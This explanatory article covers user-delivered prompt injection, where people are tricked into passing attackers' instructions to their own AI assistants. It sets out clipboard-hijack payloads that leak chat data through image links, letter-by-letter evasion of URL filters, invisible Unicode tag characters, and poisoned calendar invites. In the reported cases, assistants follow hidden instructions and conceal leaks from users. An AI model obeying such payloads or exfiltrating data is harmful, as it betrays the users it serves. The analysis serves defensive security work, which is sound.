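# Users tricked into delivering adversarial instructions to their own AI assistants

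## How an attacker's instructions reach an assistant through its own user

In a user-delivered attack, a legitimate user unknowingly gives an attacker's instructions to their own AI assistant. The attacker does not need the victim's password or access to their account. The victim only has to paste some text, click a link, try a prompt from a forum or open an assistant that a stranger has configured. The assistant then receives the attacker's instructions (the payload) along with the user's own request, and it may act on both.

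The damage depends on what the assistant can access. A chatbot with no outside connections can still leak the conversation or insert a fraudulent link into an answer. An assistant with access to a mailbox can search it and forward the results. People disagree about how to classify user-delivered attacks, in which the user gives the assistant the hostile text. In a closely related attack, the assistant encounters the text without the user's help, for example in a web page it opens or an email it summarises.

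### What the model receives

A chat assistant is a language model inside an application. The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, labels each message with a role that records its source, and passes the list to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has five roles: system for OpenAI's messages, developer for whoever built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search.

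The system prompt contains standing instructions that whoever built or configured the assistant places before the conversation. OpenAI uses both system and developer messages for this purpose. The user turn is what the model receives as the user's own message. Retrieved content is anything the application fetches during the conversation, such as web pages, files and emails. Users normally see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that a system prompt exists.

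The user label on a message doesn't show that the user wrote all of it. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users enter and also as a "catch-all" for other data given to the model, so the user may have written none of the message. The label also applies to the whole message, so if someone types a ten-word question and pastes a thousand words under it, the model normally gets one user turn of 1,010 words. OpenAI's format lets an application mark part of a message as untrusted text, but the application first has to know which part that is.

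The distinctions are even weaker inside the model. The application turns the whole list into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes its reply from all of them together. Unlike a database, which can receive commands and data through separate channels so that nothing in the data can run as a command, a language model receives everything through one channel. Markers show where each message starts and ends, and training teaches the model to give them weight, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

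A better format would not solve the problem either, because whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on what the user wants done with it. Someone who pastes an assignment sheet and writes "do this" wants the model to follow the sheet's instructions, while someone who asks for a translation of the same sheet does not. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because the line between data and instructions blurs. In December 2025, OpenAI was still warning that attacks of this kind were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

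### Which source outranks which

AI companies try to manage the problem by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by authority. It usually puts the builder above the user and the user above retrieved content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's version, the "chain of command", as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

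Root rules have the highest authority, and nobody can override them in conversation. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and then guidelines that context alone can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher source grants them some. So if a shop has told its assistant to discuss only the shop's own products, a customer cannot cancel that instruction by typing that all earlier instructions are void. The assistant should also ignore text on a web page that instructs it to forward the user's email.

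Giving text on web pages no authority is a sensible defense against hostile pages, but it can fail when users deliver the attack themselves. OpenAI treats all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages as possible instructions, and gives each instruction the authority of the message that contains it. People rarely put quotation marks around what they paste, so a sentence that would have had no authority on the attacker's web page can gain the user's authority when the user pastes it into a message.

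OpenAI's *Model Spec* discusses cases where it is unclear where an instruction came from, such as when a user pastes text without quotes and hasn't read it carefully enough to notice that it includes malicious instructions. The model should then ask the user before taking any action that could have serious consequences. In one example, the user pastes an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A postscript in the pasted text asks the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. OpenAI wants the assistant to draft the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

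Nothing in the format identifies the postscript as an attacker's, so the model has to judge whether the request is out of place. The social security numbers make this request very noticeable, but an instruction to end every reply with a small picture would look far more innocent.

OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version still ranks OpenAI first, then developers, then users. But the rule on controlling and reporting side effects, which was a root rule in 2025, is now a user-level rule. Under the 2025 text, users can explicitly override user-level rules. If that still holds, anyone who writes text that passes for the user's could in principle include an override, though much would depend on how a model treats text of doubtful origin. OpenAI also cautions that its models do not yet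 fully match the document.

### Roman Samoilenko's copied prompt

*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, by the software engineer Roman Samoilenko, describes an early demonstration of the whole path from a web page to a leak. Samoilenko tested the attack on the ChatGPT release of 14 March 2023.

1. The victim visits the attacker's web page, selects a passage and copies it. Browsers allow a page's script to react to the copying and to change what goes onto the clipboard. Samoilenko's script took the selected passage, added a prompt at the end and put the combined text on the clipboard.
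2. The victim pastes the text into ChatGPT and sends it. Passage and payload arrive together in the user turn.
3. The payload asks the model to include an image in its reply. ChatGPT's web version displayed images written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text in which a short line containing a web address stands for a picture.
4. The address in that line points to the attacker's server and has a gap in it. The payload asks the model to fill the gap with something from the conversation, for instance the program code that the model has just corrected for the user.
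5. The victim's browser comes to the image line and requests the picture from the server, as it would with any picture on any page. The request contains the full address, and the address now contains the data. The server logs it and returns a transparent image one pixel in size, so the victim sees what looks like an ordinary reply.

Sending a user's private data to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration. Many later attacks reuse the image trick, which needs no click. The trick works because, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, every request for a web address also sends the address itself to the site, and sites commonly log these addresses.

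Samoilenko stressed that he had exploited no vulnerability and had only combined tricks. Pages may alter copied text, ChatGPT could show images, and browsers load them, all as their makers intended. He also added an optional step, which he named persistent prompt injection. In this step, the payload includes instructions for the model to attach the image to every later answer, with the user's latest message written into the image's address, and not to comment on it. In his test, the server received the user's next two questions, one about the tallest building in the world and one about the first president of the United States.

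Other payloads did not use an image. In one example, an otherwise harmless text about raccoons contained an instruction that made ChatGPT end its answer with a link chosen by the attacker. Such a link could lead to a fake payment page.

Samoilenko acknowledged that the attack was unreliable. ChatGPT's output varies between runs, so a payload that worked once might fail the next time. Success also depended on the topic of the conversation, how the user phrased the following message and where the payload stood in the text. Earlier prompts and code were fairly easy to extract, but passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to services were very difficult. If ChatGPT was slow, the user might see the strange line appear letter by letter. Samoilenko gave worked examples but no success rate, so his demonstration shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often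 it would work on real victims.

His payload was also visible, so anyone who read the pasted text to the end before sending it would have found it. The first precaution he recommended was a quick look at what one has copied. That doesn't work against Unicode tag characters, which are normally invisible to people but readable by some models.

### Closing the image channel

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness, fixed it that May with a setting that generally stops the browser from loading such images. OpenAI did not start addressing the leak until December, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2023), who later added the date to *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, his note on Samoilenko's article.

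Rehberger examined the first fix in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. ChatGPT's web version now sent each image's address to a checking service before displaying the image, and the service labeled the address safe or unsafe. The criteria were secret and the results were inconsistent. Rehberger set up one address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, and nine of the 36 still loaded, enough to spell out short pieces of text one request at a time. The iPhone app did not have the check.

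ChatGPT now has a stricter rule and automatically loads only addresses that an independent crawler, a program that catalogues public web pages, has already seen. For other addresses, it looks for another site or shows the user a warning. An address with someone's private data newly written into it will not normally be in the catalogue. Rehberger pointed out in 2026, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, that an attacker with a public page for each letter can still leak data one letter at a time.

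He also said that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat. This would matter more for pasted text than for web pages, because a pasted payload could include its own approved addresses, one per letter, even if the crawler had never seen them. That is an inference from his description, and he had not recently tested the feature. The safeguard blocks one way of leaking data, but it does not stop a model from following the payload, and the fraudulent link in the raccoon example needs no private data in its address.

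### Four routes and three labels

Samoilenko named his method "copied prompt injection". Greshake and colleagues used a wider term, "User-Driven Injections", in the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, and thought such attacks might be even simpler than the others they described. The term covers snippets with a hidden prompt that a user carelessly copies into ChatGPT. It also covers persuasion, where the attacker circulates a prompt with instructions in a different language and promises an astonishing answer. The category doesn't fit the paper's main definition well, because that definition concerns text that an application is likely to retrieve, and a pasted snippet comes from the user.

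There are now at least four ways a user can deliver a payload. The user may copy text containing it from a web page or document, as in Samoilenko's case. The user may also click a prefilled-prompt link, which opens an assistant with the attacker's prompt already entered and, in some products, already sent. Shared prompts and templates can contain a payload that the user then runs on purpose. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* describes a version of the image leak in which the victim submits a prompt supplied by the attacker. Finally, a third party can configure a custom assistant with the payload in its instructions and offer it to other people. Rehberger built a demonstration assistant named "The Thief" that tried to get users to reveal their email address and password, as SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External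 Server* reported.

Pasted text, prefilled prompts and shared prompts all end up in the user turn, but the maker of a custom assistant writes its system prompt. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, that maker can hold the role of developer, which ranks above the user, so an attacker who makes a custom assistant can give it instructions that take priority over the user's.

Some classify these attacks as social engineering, which means getting a person, rather than a machine, to take the step the attack needs. Others call them indirect prompt injection, because a third party wrote the instructions and placed them in content that the model processes. Still others call them direct prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in the user's input. This groups them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its own safety rules and are usually written by the person using it.

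A company that regards the attack as social engineering may decline to treat a report of it as a vulnerability, arguing that its product did what the user asked. If it regards the attack as prompt injection, it has something to fix, though it is not obvious whether that should be the model's training, the application that accepts the paste, or the feature that lets the data out. OpenAI's December 2023 fix addressed the last of these. The label also affects who is blamed. Samoilenko granted that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but he thought they were so easy to trick that the attack still needed a proper fix, and he wanted OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from showing such images altogether.

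The safety figures that companies publish also vary with the route an attack takes. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker. When the malicious instructions were in content that an agent processed, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The tests also differed in other ways, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. A pasted payload resembles both kinds of attack, because it arrives through the chat but is contained in someone else's text. It is therefore unclear which rate, if either, applies to a user who pastes text without checking it.

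## The view that this is social engineering

A user-delivered attack cannot begin until the user acts. In Samoilenko's demonstration, the victim had to copy the text, paste it and press send, and people who call such attacks social engineering think this is the step that matters. The attacker never breaks into an account or gets around an access control. The assistant follows a message from its own logged-in user, as its makers intended. Someone who will paste anything a stranger offers could also lose money or passwords to that stranger without any AI.

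Perplexity, which makes an AI search assistant, argued much of this in reply to a bug report in December 2025. The browser security company LayerX had built a web page with a custom font that changed how each letter looked. Visitors saw instructions for running a command on their computer, which would have given an attacker control of it. AI assistants read the page's underlying text, which was mostly video game fan fiction. LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe, and none noticed the danger. Perplexity answered that the scenario was "similar to a user reading bad advice on any website" and choosing to follow it. It said nobody had gained unauthorised access to user data or bypassed any authentication.

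Anthropic rejected the report under a policy that excludes social engineering. Google first gave it high priority, then closed it on 27 January 2026 because the scenario was "overly reliant on social engineering". The attacker's instructions in this case went to the person, so it wasn't a user-delivered attack, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

Supporters of this view also argue that a company can fix a flaw in its software but can't anticipate every story that might persuade someone to paste something. They add that an assistant would annoy people who paste instructions on purpose if it questioned every one.

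WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* gives this argument some support. The security company attacked Google's assistant, Gemini, through an email, and found that Google had already blocked the techniques it tried for leaking data automatically or after a single click. It could still get Gemini to pass on a false message, but the user then had to believe the message and submit a so-called activation code, which gave the attacker the confidential information. If WithSecure is right, social engineering still worked after Google had done a good deal of work on the software.

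### Google's answer to FireTail

Google gave its best-known version of this answer to Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail who had tested six assistants with invisible Unicode tag characters. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* describes the simplest test, in which the visible text was a request for five random words. Invisible characters in the same prompt contained a different instruction, and Gemini printed "FireTail" instead. Someone who copied such a prompt from a web page would have delivered the attack while seeing only the harmless request.

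Markopoulos also put hidden text into Google Calendar, which Gemini can read on a user's behalf. Writing as vict0ni, he described an invitation whose title appeared to be "Meeting", while Gemini read a longer title that described the meeting as optional. He also replaced the description, the meeting link and the organiser's details, and one payload named Barack Obama as the organiser. The victim did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read the event as soon as it was on the calendar.

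In another example, a shopping reviewer could praise a phone in visible text and add an invisible recommendation for a scam shop, which an AI summary might then repeat to customers. The most serious case concerned email. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* quoted the researchers' warning that hidden commands in an email could make a connected assistant search the inbox for sensitive items and send out contact details. Press reports gave results for the calendar and shopping examples but described the email attack only as a possibility.

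Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable to ASCII smuggling, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude appeared to remove the hidden characters. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* lists Grok as vulnerable through posts on X and DeepSeek through prompts. The DeepSeek finding therefore concerned text that a user enters, while Grok and Gemini could also receive the hidden text in material that other people had posted or sent.

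Markopoulos reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025. Google decided to take no action, and FireTail then published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, citing FireTail, reported that Google believed the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Tom's Guide had asked Google for comment and had no reply when it published, so the public knows Google's reasoning mainly through FireTail, which disagreed with it.

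Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted Google's answer as making the user responsible. Google didn't quite say that in the quoted remarks, where it made one claim about what the attack can lead to and another about whether a fix would help.

FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, disputed the claim about the fix, arguing that eliminating social engineering risks does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. He recommended that organisations consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar until Google dealt with the problem.

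Google does not appear to have publicly withdrawn its answer as of October 2026. It rejected LayerX's report on similar grounds four months after Markopoulos wrote to the company. Google may have changed how Gemini handles the characters without announcing the change.

### Pasted code and pasted commands

Google's answer follows an old practice in web security. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker runs their own code inside a website the victim is using, normally by exploiting a flaw in the site. The code can then do much of what the victim can do there. In self-XSS, the attacker persuades the victim to run the code. Browsers include a console for programmers, and code pasted there runs with the access of the open page. For example, an attacker might promise a way to read other people's private messages, but supply code that gives the attacker access to the victim's account.

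Google won't file a bug for self-XSS, in which an attacker convinces someone to paste code into the browser's developer tools. Its *Do-it-yourself XSS* explains that "there is nothing that a web application could do to prevent the attack". HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, takes much the same position in its *Core Ineligible Findings*. It closes self-XSS reports as invalid unless the attack can reach a different account, though it allows rare exceptions for reports with a clear effect on security. According to a Packt textbook chapter, *Sandboxed and Self-XSS*, most bounty programmes exclude self-XSS mainly because it relies on social engineering.

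Browser makers added a defense anyway. Chrome and Firefox can block an inexperienced user's attempt to paste code into the console and show a warning about scams. The user must then type "allow pasting" before the browser accepts the code. Facebook also displays a warning when someone opens the console on its site, so web applications can provide some defense too.

ClickFix is a more recent attack in which the victim runs a command outside the browser. The victim sees a fake error message or a fake test to prove they are human. A script on the page puts a command on the clipboard, much as Samoilenko's script put a prompt there. The victim then follows instructions on the page to open the Windows Run box, paste the command and press Enter. The command typically downloads malware. Some attackers end a long command with a harmless phrase, because the Run box is small and the victim may see only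 that phrase.

ClickFix is a good example for the social engineering view, because the attacker needs no flaw in Windows, which runs the victim's command exactly as it would an administrator's. LayerX's font page works on the same principle, with an AI assistant falsely reassuring the victim. But in both cases the victim carries out the attacker's instruction, whereas in a user-delivered attack the assistant does, and the victim may only want a summary.

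MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes attacks that depend on the victim in this way in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack techniques. It calls the technique User Execution. The attacker relies on a user's action, such as opening a file, clicking a link or pasting a command, to get malicious code running, and has often deceived the user first. ClickFix belongs in the copy-and-paste version of the technique. A pasted prompt fits less closely, because it is ordinary language and leads to an action only if the model follows it.

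Classifying an attack as User Execution doesn't settle whether the software is at fault. The catalogue describes the steps of an attack, and one attack can involve several techniques. If a victim opens a document that exploits a bug in a word processor, the attacker has relied on both the user and the bug, and the maker is still expected to fix the bug.

### Attacks that need no pasting

Markopoulos's report described two kinds of attack, and Google gave the same answer to both. In one, the user has to paste a prompt containing invisible text. In the other, the attacker sends a calendar invitation, and the user only has to ask Gemini about their own schedule. Google's help page *Social Engineering* defines social engineering as content that tricks users into doing something they would do only for a trusted entity, such as revealing confidential information. Asking an assistant what is on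 one's calendar is not that kind of action.

Google could reply that it was talking about the result of the attack. A false organiser or meeting link does little harm until the user believes it and, for example, follows the link, so the deception would come at the end, after Gemini has repeated the false details. This is a fair reading of Google's words, and it covers the calendar spoof and the scam shop. It does not cover the email attack, if that attack works, because the assistant would search the inbox and send the data without the user having to believe anything.

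A leak of this sort did occur in another test. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes how researchers at Miggo Security put instructions into the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked whether they were free on a certain day, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could see. It told the user only that the time was free. Miggo reported this to Google, which added protections.

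Miggo's test used ordinary visible language, so it doesn't prove that invisible characters could have caused the same leak. But invisible characters are just another way to write an instruction, and Markopoulos had already shown that Gemini read them in calendar events. There is little reason to think the same instruction stops being a security problem when the user can't read it.

A case from the security company SafeBreach casts doubt on the idea that Google acts when Gemini leaks data by itself but declines when a person has to be fooled. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), SafeBreach sent Gemini users specially written notifications through services such as WhatsApp. One example asked in the user's own language whether to turn on a lamp, then told Gemini in Thai, which the user could not read, to ignore the question and cut the room's power. When the user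 said yes to the lamp, Gemini could take this as permission for the hidden request. SafeBreach told Google about the attack in August 2025, and Google mitigated it in mid-November, two months after Markopoulos's report, even though the attack depended on deceiving the user.

The cases may still be consistent. SafeBreach's attack defeated a safeguard that was supposed to make Gemini wait for the user's consent, and companies that dismiss social engineering often stress that no such control has failed. If this is Google's reason, it can't decide a case by whether the user was tricked. It would have to ask whether the product did something the user had not authorised, even when the user pasted the hidden text.

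### What the user could judge, and what a fix could do

Most social engineering gives the victim something to doubt, such as a slightly wrong sender's address or a strange request, so a careful person has some chance of noticing. But a person who reads every visible word of a prompt can still miss hidden tag characters. Hidden characters can also defeat checks by people who approve an AI system's actions, because those people don't see them on the screen, according to *Ascii Smuggling* in the documentation for garak, a tool for testing language models.

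Defenders of the view can answer that the user still chose to trust the source, and that ClickFix victims often can't see or understand the whole command either. That is true, but judging the source is a lot to expect of people who use assistants for translation and summaries. Pasting text that somebody else wrote is an ordinary way to use these products, while very few people ever need to paste a stranger's code into a browser console. The argument about people who will paste anything therefore applies much better to the console than to the chat window.

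The comparison with self-XSS also weakens Google's claim about the fix. A website has little control over what its users do in the browser console, but the maker of an assistant receives the entire prompt and can delete tag characters before the model reads them. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to do so when Markopoulos tested them. Some flag emoji also use these characters, but a filter could make an exception for valid flags.

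In 2026, Microsoft found that removing invisible characters can help even where no AI is involved. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* describes finance-themed emails whose senders put these characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would miss those words. The company had been searching for hidden instructions to AI assistants, but this campaign accounted for about 96% of the messages its search flagged. Microsoft advised organisations to strip or normalise the characters before checking email for spam and phishing. This counts against the idea that a technical fix can't make people less prone to social engineering, though it doesn't measure how much a filter would protect Gemini's users.

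Google has itself used software against social engineering. Its Safe Browsing service warns people about dangerous websites, and Pindrop's *Google Expands Social Engineering Protection* (2016) reported that the company was extending it to deceptive content such as fake download buttons. A fake button works only if the victim clicks it, and Google evidently thought a warning could help some of the people who would otherwise do so.

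Email macros are another precedent. Attackers used to send office documents containing malicious macros, which are small programs, and persuade people to switch them on. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, even though the attack required the victim to take part. The researcher Marco Figueroa called prompt injections "the new email macros" in a separate case involving hidden text in emails that Gemini summarised, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025).

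Figueroa's case also supports Google's best reply on this point. Attackers have other ways to hide text from a reader, and deleting tag characters would not stop them. Attackers can also switch methods when one is blocked, as those using ClickFix do when they avoid the browser's paste warning by sending victims to the Run box. And a company can add a warning out of caution without accepting that its product had a vulnerability, as browser makers did with self-XSS.

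All of this is reasonable, but it only shows that a filter would be incomplete, as spam filters are. Google made the stronger claim that action would not make users less prone to the attack, but the little of its reply that is public doesn't explain why removing text that no user can see would fail to help. The social engineering view is more convincing when the payload is visible and the attacker has to persuade someone to use it, because that person at least has a chance to refuse.

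Attacks that researchers call prompt injection can also vary in how much deception they need. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes two attacks on Gemini that needed almost no social engineering. In one, the attacker put instructions into a log entry that Gemini's cloud assistant later summarised. In the other, the attacker used a browser trick to add a search query to the victim's history, which Gemini later used to personalise its answers. Tenable contrasted these with better-known attacks that require more from the victim, and treated the amount of social engineering as one property of an attack, along with its visibility and duration.

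## The view that this is prompt injection, indirect or direct

People who classify user-delivered attacks as prompt injection care less about how the user came to hand over the text than about whether an attacker wrote instructions that the model followed. Someone who pastes in an article and asks for a summary wants only a summary. If the assistant also searches their email, the software has failed, whether or not the person should have been more careful.

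Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether an attack is direct or indirect when the user is tricked into delivering it. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, opened in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the current page and would follow instructions there that the user couldn't see. That is a standard case of indirect prompt injection. If the user instead copied the same page into a chat window and asked the same question, some definitions would classify the attack as direct, even though the attacker, the payload and the harm could all be identical.

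This happens because some definitions depend on who wrote the instructions and others on the channel that carried them to the model. A few also depend on what the user knew.

### Who wrote the instructions

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues described the attacks known in early 2023 as mostly people attacking their own copy of a model, or a public one such as ChatGPT, to get around content restrictions or read an application's hidden instructions. They studied attacks in which the prompt comes from someone other than the user, and named them indirect prompt injection.

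The paper lists several ways to deliver an indirect prompt injection. An attacker can leave the payload on a website for a search engine to retrieve, or send it in an email that an assistant will process. The attacker can also trick users into entering the payload themselves. The paper counts this as indirect injection even though the text arrives in the user's own message. An attacker can hide any of these payloads, for instance by using a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

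Authorship is a sensible test because it separates the attacker from the victim. A company can reasonably suspend the account of a user who writes an attack, but suspending a user who pasted a stranger's payload punishes the person who was attacked. Authorship also affects what the attacker can do. An attacker typing to the assistant can read each reply and try new wording, while one who puts a payload on a web page has to write it in advance and may never learn whether it worked, unless the payload makes the assistant send something back.

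But authorship alone is too broad a test. An office worker who pastes in a manager's list of corrections and asks the assistant to make them is also giving it instructions that someone else wrote, and nobody would call that an attack. The test must also require that the user didn't mean to adopt the instructions.

It is also hard to apply during an attack. An investigator who has the attacker's web page can work out afterwards who wrote what, but an assistant that receives a thousand words in one message usually can't.

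### Which channel carried them

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, defined the two kinds by channel instead. They studied OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that runs continuously, remembers earlier sessions and can use tools to send messages or change files. At each step, the agent works from an observation that combines the user's input with outside content, tool results and stored memories. If *x* is the user's input, *z* is outside content and *δ* is the payload, their definitions come to this:

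- In a direct injection, *x* becomes *x* ⊕ *δ*.
- In an indirect injection, *z* becomes *z* ⊕ *δ*, and *x* may stay harmless.

The symbol ⊕ means that the attacker adds the payload to existing text. Outside content includes web pages, posts, emails and messages that the agent fetches or reads. Manipulated tool results and poisoned memories each have their own category.

In a direct injection, the attacker "controls (or influences)" the user-facing input. "Controls" describes a person typing an attack, while "influences" is broad enough to include Samoilenko's altered clipboard text. Neither formula specifies who typed *x* or whether that person knew about *δ*, so a pasted payload is a direct injection by this test.

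The channel has a big practical advantage over authorship because the application can detect whether text came from the chat box or a web search, even when it can't identify who wrote it. The channel also helps explain why an attack works, since pasting can give a web page's text the user's authority. Calling the attack indirect whether the user pasted the text or the assistant fetched it would hide this difference, which developers need to know about.

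Developers also choose defenses by channel. Wang and colleagues tested one that puts markers, called delimiters, around inputs to separate harmless content from malicious content. They used direct injections to try to change an entry in the agent's long-term memory, with 40 test cases for each type of memory task, then checked the agent's files to see whether the entry had changed. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 60.4% to 71.5% of the time, depending on the model. Delimiters reduced this to 26.0% to 31.2%, and a defense that gave the agent fixed rules against certain harmful actions reduced it to 17.3% to 20.4%.

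Those rates are hard to apply to someone pasting an article. If the question and the article arrive as one message, the application first has to work out where to put the delimiters. The three models tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini, are also much less capable than the best models of 2026. The study also assumed an attacker who can watch the agent's replies and tool calls and adapt to them, which fits a person typing to the agent much better than a stranger whose text the user happened to copy.

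The same study tested indirect injections by putting payloads into tool results and counting how often the agent then used a tool the attacker chose. Without a defense, the most effective attack succeeded 52.7% to 66.8% of the time. The results don't show which channel is safer, because changing a memory and triggering a tool are different tasks. Neither test involved a tricked user.

The channel test also has the awkward result that small choices in product design can change the label. A recruiter who attaches a résumé as a file may be carrying out an indirect injection without knowing it. If the recruiter instead pastes the text into the message because that is quicker, the injection becomes direct, although the applicant's attack on the recruiter is the same.

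### OWASP's changing definition

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on application security, ranks prompt injection first in its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Companies often use the list in audits and security questionnaires, so its wording affects what they test for.

The 2023 edition of OWASP's *LLM01* treated direct prompt injection as another name for jailbreaking, which occurred when "a malicious user overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt". Indirect injection came from "external sources that can be controlled by an attacker, such as websites or files". In one example, an unsuspecting employee used a model to summarize a résumé that contained hidden praise for the applicant. OWASP called this indirect, even though the employee had chosen to give the model the document.

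A pasted payload fits neither definition well. The attack isn't direct, because the user isn't malicious, and it isn't clearly indirect, because the user's own message isn't obviously an external source. A tester who used these definitions as a checklist could test whether hostile users can extract the system prompt and whether hostile websites can take over the assistant, but never test what happens when an honest user pastes hostile text.

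The defenses OWASP recommended against indirect injection only partly work against a pasted payload. Asking the user to approve actions such as sending or deleting email would help, since the user would at least see a request they hadn't made. Keeping external content separate from user prompts does little when the user has already mixed the two. Developers therefore can't choose defenses just by labeling the attack direct or indirect.

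The next edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, addressed some of this by dropping the malicious user from the definition. Direct injection now covers anything a user enters that makes the model behave in an unintended or surprising way. It can be intentional, as when an attacker writes a hostile prompt, or unintentional, as in "a user inadvertently providing input that triggers unexpected behavior". SC Media described the change as a move from a fairly narrow view, closely tied to jailbreaks, to a broader one.

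A less noticeable edit, which matters just as much for copied text, is that the 2025 edition applies to all prompt injection the remark that people might be unable to see or read the payload. In 2023, the remark appeared only in the definition of indirect injection, which made sense if every direct attacker had written their own prompt. Under the 2025 wording, a direct injection can contain text that the user never saw.

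Even so, "unintentional" is an odd word for a user-delivered attack. The attacker wrote the payload deliberately and the user delivered it by accident, so the attack fits both sides of OWASP's contrast between intentional and unintentional injection. OWASP's own example has the same problem. A company puts an instruction in a job description to identify applications written with AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it uses a language model to improve their résumé and triggers the detection. OWASP calls this "Unintentional Injection", although the company intended it. OWASP also doesn't say whether the injection is direct or indirect, which could depend on whether the applicant pasted the job description or gave the model a link to it.

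OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the new edition defines a direct injection as one that comes from a user or from someone with the user's access path. In an indirect injection, the model takes in content from an external source that the user neither wrote nor saw. If this paraphrase is accurate, the definition depends on how the text reached the model, who wrote it and whether the user saw it, and these criteria can conflict. When a user pastes in invisible instructions from a website, the injection is direct because the user supplied the input, but it sounds indirect because the user neither wrote nor saw the instructions and they came from an external source.

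Suppose instead that the payload is visible, and the user reads it, notices nothing wrong and pastes it. The indirect definition no longer fits because the user has seen the text, even though the same stranger wrote it and the model receives it through the same channel.

### CrowdStrike's separate entry for unwitting users

The security company CrowdStrike avoids part of this problem by using many more categories. Its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 220 techniques, covering direct and indirect routes into a model and ways of wording the payload. In July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions, including Unwitting User Context-Data Injection (IM0018).

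In this technique, the attacker tricks the user into adding malicious instructions to data that an AI system will process. The user's own prompt can be harmless. For example, someone might paste a customer's note containing hidden instructions into the company's sales database and later ask an assistant to summarise the account. The model receives the instructions when it reads the record. Forwarding an email, opening a support ticket or uploading an attachment can have the same effect.

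CrowdStrike contrasts this with tricking the user into submitting a malicious prompt directly. Its taxonomy has an entry called Unwitting User Delivery (IM0005), which, judging by its name, covers the direct version. The difference would then depend on whether the user pastes the payload into the chat box, where it is part of the prompt, or into something like a customer record, where it is part of the data around the prompt.

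The announcement did not assign IM0018 to the direct or the indirect branch. The indirect branch seems to fit better, because CrowdStrike describes indirect injection as hiding attacks in the data that agents consume, and the customer note is a clear case. Wang and colleagues' formulas give the same answer, since the payload is in content that the agent reads and the user's request is clean. Unwitting User Delivery is harder to place because, like any other pasted payload, it would be direct by channel and indirect by authorship.

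Some of CrowdStrike's examples of IM0018 involve very little action by the user, such as compromised browser extensions and synchronisation tools that add malicious text to a trusted location on the user's behalf. Unlike someone who pastes a note, a person whose browser extension secretly edits a document hasn't handed anything to their assistant. The entry is therefore wider than user-delivered attacks, although the two overlap a good deal.

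Names like these are useful because they record the user's ignorance separately from other facts about the attack. "Unwitting user" describes what the person knew, and "context data" describes where the payload was. A security team can use both facts, whereas the word "direct" alone might lead it to assume that the employee who pasted the note was the attacker.

### Why "jailbreak" fits only some cases

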